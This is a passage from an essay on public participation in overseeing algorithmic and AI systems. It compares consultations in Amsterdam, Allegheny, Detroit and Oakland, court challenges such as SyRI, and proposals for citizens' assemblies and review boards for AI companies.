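In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, although the project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city council agreed with his decision on April 17, 2024. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000 in staff time and other internal expenses, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city would probably have continued with Smart Check against the Participation Council's advice if the pilot had shown no bias. The Participation Council had told the city to stop 20 months before the alderman did, and in the meantime the city corrected the model and tried it on real applicants. Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping was that the city could not rule out discrimination, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city's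 research platform concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check, and points out that the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns, but this doesn't show that the Participation Council influenced the decision.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and outside adviser to the city, also recommended ending the project in early November 2023, a few weeks before the alderman's announcement. But he had criticized the project in a letter before the pilot, and the city went ahead anyway. The main change since then was the pilot results. The Participation Council may have helped indirectly by making discrimination a central issue early on, although the childcare scandal had already given Dutch politicians a reason to worry about it. The project most likely ended because bad or uncertain results reached an elected official who would have to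 defend them in public.

Ending the project also left applicants with the caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the return to the old process as a decision in itself. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the old process discriminated. A veto in 2022 would have saved money and kept applicants out of an experiment, but it would not have fixed that process. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city had consulted them on a fraud-detection tool, so none of these proposals was up for decision.

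### Engagement in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone calls its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The tool scores the family's risk to help staff decide whether to investigate. The county commissioned an ethical review and several evaluations, and has presented the process as a model of responsible practice. In its published FAQ, the county describes community engagement as a priority throughout and reports six meetings about the project.

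In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) closely read these documents and others from Detroit and Oakland, 22 in all. They argue that Allegheny engaged people instead of giving them influence. The "external stakeholders" named in the county's process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. At the community meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The ethical review concentrated on accuracy. None of the documents records a discussion of whether the county should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child.

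Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap" in which agencies record participation in categories they choose beforehand, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A complaint about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to build the system doesn't, so the demand goes unrecorded.

The study relies on documents, so it shows what the county wrote down, not what people said in the meetings or whether anyone acted on it. The county may have heard from families without recording it. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development report on the tool, also co-authored a 2019 study of affected communities' views on such algorithms, so at least one person close to the project had heard their objections. Pandey and Saxena selected the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, included only one community document for each, and reported no measure of how consistently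 they coded the texts.

Smart Check also counts against part of their explanation. Amsterdam's own website records the Participation Council's demand to end the project and its reasons. The demand was clear, but the city still refused it. Better records would help outsiders judge a consultation, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### Hearings in Detroit, approval in Oakland

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Years of organized opposition followed. At a hearing in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased and that majority-white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member justified his vote by citing the wishes of crime victims. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the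 city adopts new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police largely define themselves.

Oakland's surveillance ordinance forbids the city council to approve a new surveillance technology until it has considered a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of nine civilian volunteers. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's relative success to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any particular consultation, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports.

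| System | Who got a hearing | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare screening, Amsterdam | Benefit recipients and advocates | The alderman and the city council | The alderman ended it after the pilot |
| Family screening, Allegheny | Mainly professionals, on the written record | The county | The county introduced it in 2016 |
| Facial recognition, Detroit | Residents at public hearings | The city council | The council extended the contract |
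| Surveillance technology, Oakland | The privacy commission | The city council, after considering the commission's advice | Reviews, and a lawsuit over missing documents |

Oakland's council holds the veto, but it has to hear from the commission first. The commission's review is of little use if the agency under review controls the evidence. The commission had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

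### Contesting a system from outside

People without a seat on any council can still complain, sue, strike or campaign. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Public-interest groups took part in 31 of them, affected individuals in 26, unions and other professional groups in 14, and regulators in 12. Thirty disputes involved the institution's conduct, including secrecy and poor human review, 24 involved the system's design, and only 15 involved its outputs, such as a false answer or a wrongful match.

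In 16 of the 43 cases, the organization at least partly abandoned the disputed system or practice. Six cases produced only a symbolic result or none. The researchers chose well-documented and prominent cases, and an unsuccessful complaint by one tenant seldom makes the news, so these figures aren't success rates. The cases are more useful for comparing what helped.

Some objectors won within days or weeks. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the results that decide university places in England. Students protested, and within days the government went back to teacher-assessed grades. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot that had given users weight-loss tips. In both cases the harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible, and a replacement was available. São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition system despite opposition,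 partly because most of the harm had not yet happened and the operator had already invested in the system. Smart Check resembled the first two cases in that a replacement was available, since Amsterdam still had its caseworkers.

Organizations resisted in several ways. Idaho called the formula behind its budgets for disabled people's care a trade secret. The people affected then shifted from disputing the formula's accuracy to arguing that they had a right to a fair chance to challenge a cut. They sued in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017, but Idaho was so slow to carry it out that a court held the state in contempt in 2025. Pi and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as a separate stage that needs its own planning. The facial recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying European fines by arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction.

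### What a court can do

Dutch courts had already shown what a binding decision can achieve. The national government's System Risk Indication program (SyRI) combined personal records from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighborhoods. Civil rights groups, a large trade union and two well-known writers sued the state.

On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated. The court declared that the law had no binding effect, and the government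 did not appeal.

In the SyRI case, the state had to justify the intrusion, so the judges didn't have to find that the system had harmed a particular person. Secrecy weakened the state's case. Amsterdam's Participation Council also complained that the city's use of data was disproportionate, but the council could only advise.

A court can rule on an AI system only if someone is willing to sue and the system may have breached a legal right. It can strike down a law, but it leaves the replacement to the government. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for a police data system in the state of Hesse. The state amended its law later that year, and in 2024 a civil rights group filed a new complaint. Human rights conventions mainly bind governments, so they are harder to use in court against a private chatbot company.

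### Does oversight require binding power?

If a company or agency can reject any advice, nobody outside can get its system changed or stopped without its consent. Critics conclude that purely advisory participation isn't oversight, however well the organizers run it. Advice can still lead to changes, such as Amsterdam's removal of the variables, but it tends to work when the organization loses little by agreeing, whereas people need oversight most when it would lose a lot.

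The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that every public panel needs a veto. A court, a regulator or an elected council can hold the binding power, while a panel supplies its evidence and priorities. The argument does rule out an arrangement in which nobody outside the organization can stop it.

Participants often lack confidential information about risks. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew more than its survey participants about the dangers of political messages tailored to individuals, and an uninformed veto could do real damage. A small group bound to confidentiality, like a jury, can receive some of this information. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance, within which officials could respond quickly to an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. This gives ordinary people the questions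 that depend least on secret technical detail.

Companies can also object that they bear the liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed, and nobody would have held a citizens' panel responsible. This is a strong reason not to let a panel order a company to offer a risky feature. It is a weaker objection to a panel that can only forbid things, since companies already obey prohibitions from regulators. But some prohibitions increase a company's legal risk. If a panel banned referrals to the police and a user then killed someone, the victim's family would sue the company. A law that made such a ban binding would have to protect companies that complied.

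Majorities can be wrong, or at least careless of the people their decisions harm. San Francisco's elected supervisors banned city use of facial recognition in 2019 by eight votes to one. In March 2024 the city's voters weakened that oversight by allowing the police to adopt surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later. People who seldom deal with the police could vote for this with little risk to themselves. Courts, basic rights and rules that give the affected group extra weight provide some protection against such votes. Letting a company's executives decide instead of the majority does not provide that protection, because they answer to even fewer of the people affected.

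The risk of capture grows with a panel's power, because nobody needs to bribe or mislead a body whose advice they can ignore. Choosing members by lot for a single term makes it harder to buy influence over them, but whoever writes the briefing papers can still steer them. Oakland's experience suggests a less obvious danger, that a department may fail to supply the documents a panel needs. A panel with real power therefore needs its own staff, a budget that the organization it oversees cannot cut, and a legal right to records.

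### Why companies keep the final say

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), an essay for the California Law Review, applies the argument to Anthropic's constitution. Abiri, a law professor, praises the constitution as serious and transparent, but argues that publishing it doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. In his view, its thoroughness makes matters worse, because questions that the public should debate look settled.

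Abiri also criticizes the scope of Anthropic's constitution. It covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The limits Anthropic defended were in its contract rather than its constitution. Abiri concludes that such questions should be settled by legislatures, treaties and the public, and shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

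The example also makes his proposal look harder. The demand for fewer restrictions came from an elected government, so moving authority from companies to public institutions would not by itself have protected anyone from surveillance. Any transfer of power would also have to limit the government.

Abiri's strongest evidence is that Anthropic ran a public experiment in 2023 and then published a constitution that doesn't mention it. But he overstates the difference the public made. The public's list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, which he describes as 50% divergence. Leaving an idea off a list doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it, and many of the public's additions, such as accessibility for disabled people, would hardly have been controversial at Anthropic.

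Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that Anthropic has the final say over safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing its models, not because it has special wisdom. They add that a model that chose its own overseer would be dangerous. That is a good reason for Claude not to take orders from a self-appointed public panel, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic shouldn't bind itself to a public panel, since Claude would still be following the company's official decisions. When OpenAI turned down its participants' proposals, it cited safety and the effects of a rule at scale. These reasons support a power to delay a public decision or send it back with new evidence more than they support an unlimited right to refuse.

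### A duty to respond

The smallest reform would require whoever consults the public to respond to its recommendations. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a 2019 decree created a permanent citizens' council. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations of the council's assemblies and give reasons for any it rejects. For an AI system, whoever consults the public could be required to reply in writing to each recommendation before release, including demands not to release the system. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have had to explain why finding errors in a small share of applications justified scoring every applicant.

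An organization can satisfy such a duty with empty reasons, or delay its reply, as Snohomish County's council seems to have done. The duty would work better with a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as suspending the system until the organization replies.

An assembly's advice sometimes becomes law because politicians want it to. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to impersonate famous people. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, organizers chose 447 people who reflected the population to deliberate online in groups of ten. Tang reports that 85% agreed with the resulting package and the rest could accept it, that several parties supported legislation, and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang helped organize the process, and the drop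 reflects enforcement of the law as well as the assembly's advice. Few voters or politicians wanted to defend scammers, so the case offers little evidence of what happens when an assembly opposes a powerful interest.

### Independent review boards

A board can have binding authority over some decisions and only advise on others. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to hear disputes about posts on its platforms, works this way. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations. The board can therefore restore a person's post but cannot change the rule Meta used to remove it. An AI company that copied this design might let a board overturn individual account bans while the company kept control of its policy on when to call the police.

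A stronger board would review rules as well as cases. It could suspend a feature while it investigated, and a set number of complaints or consultation participants could trigger a review. Pandey and Saxena recommend writing a board's authority into law before any consultation begins and making a yearly compliance review a condition of continued use. Legislators would also have to decide who appoints the members. The company can choose sympathetic people if it makes the appointments, while a government that makes them gains influence over what a chatbot may say about it. Dividing appointments between an elected legislature and a lottery among residents would reduce both risks.

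### A global assembly

No national board can set limits for companies in other countries. In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a worldwide process in three stages. AI models would first interview huge numbers of people and, within months, draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. Smaller groups would then deliberate online and revise the draft. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly, ideally under the United Nations.

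Consulting the public with AI is attractive mainly because it is fast. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But people who use a chatbot are only part of the public it affects, and the companies would be running a consultation about limits on themselves. Landemore acknowledges that the participants may be unrepresentative and that the models tend to understate the world's moral diversity. She expects the later stages to correct these faults. If those stages never take place, the companies will have a document that appears to express the will of humanity but whose faults were never corrected.

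The final text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it. Landemore expects those who refuse to take part to lose access to shared research or chip supplies, but somebody would have to impose those penalties, and the countries that control the chips are among those most likely to refuse.

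A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) gave a different reason for an assembly. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that AI development should slow down, but each company, and each government, fears that its rivals will continue. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

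Suppose a company gets 4 if both it and its rival slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever the rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing when *p* is above 75%. A company with that much confidence in its rival doesn't have to be forced to slow down.

Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

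The proposal works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice at every value of *p*, so a witness can't change the decision. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from leading in AI may see its position this way. An assembly of ordinary people also couldn't inspect a data center or tell whether a training run had broken an agreement, so it would depend on technical inspectors.

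A global citizens' assembly could decide what inspectors should look for and how much risk is too much. AI companies now decide both for themselves. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organizers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The assembly's conclusions on AI would bind a company only if governments wrote them into law or international agreements.
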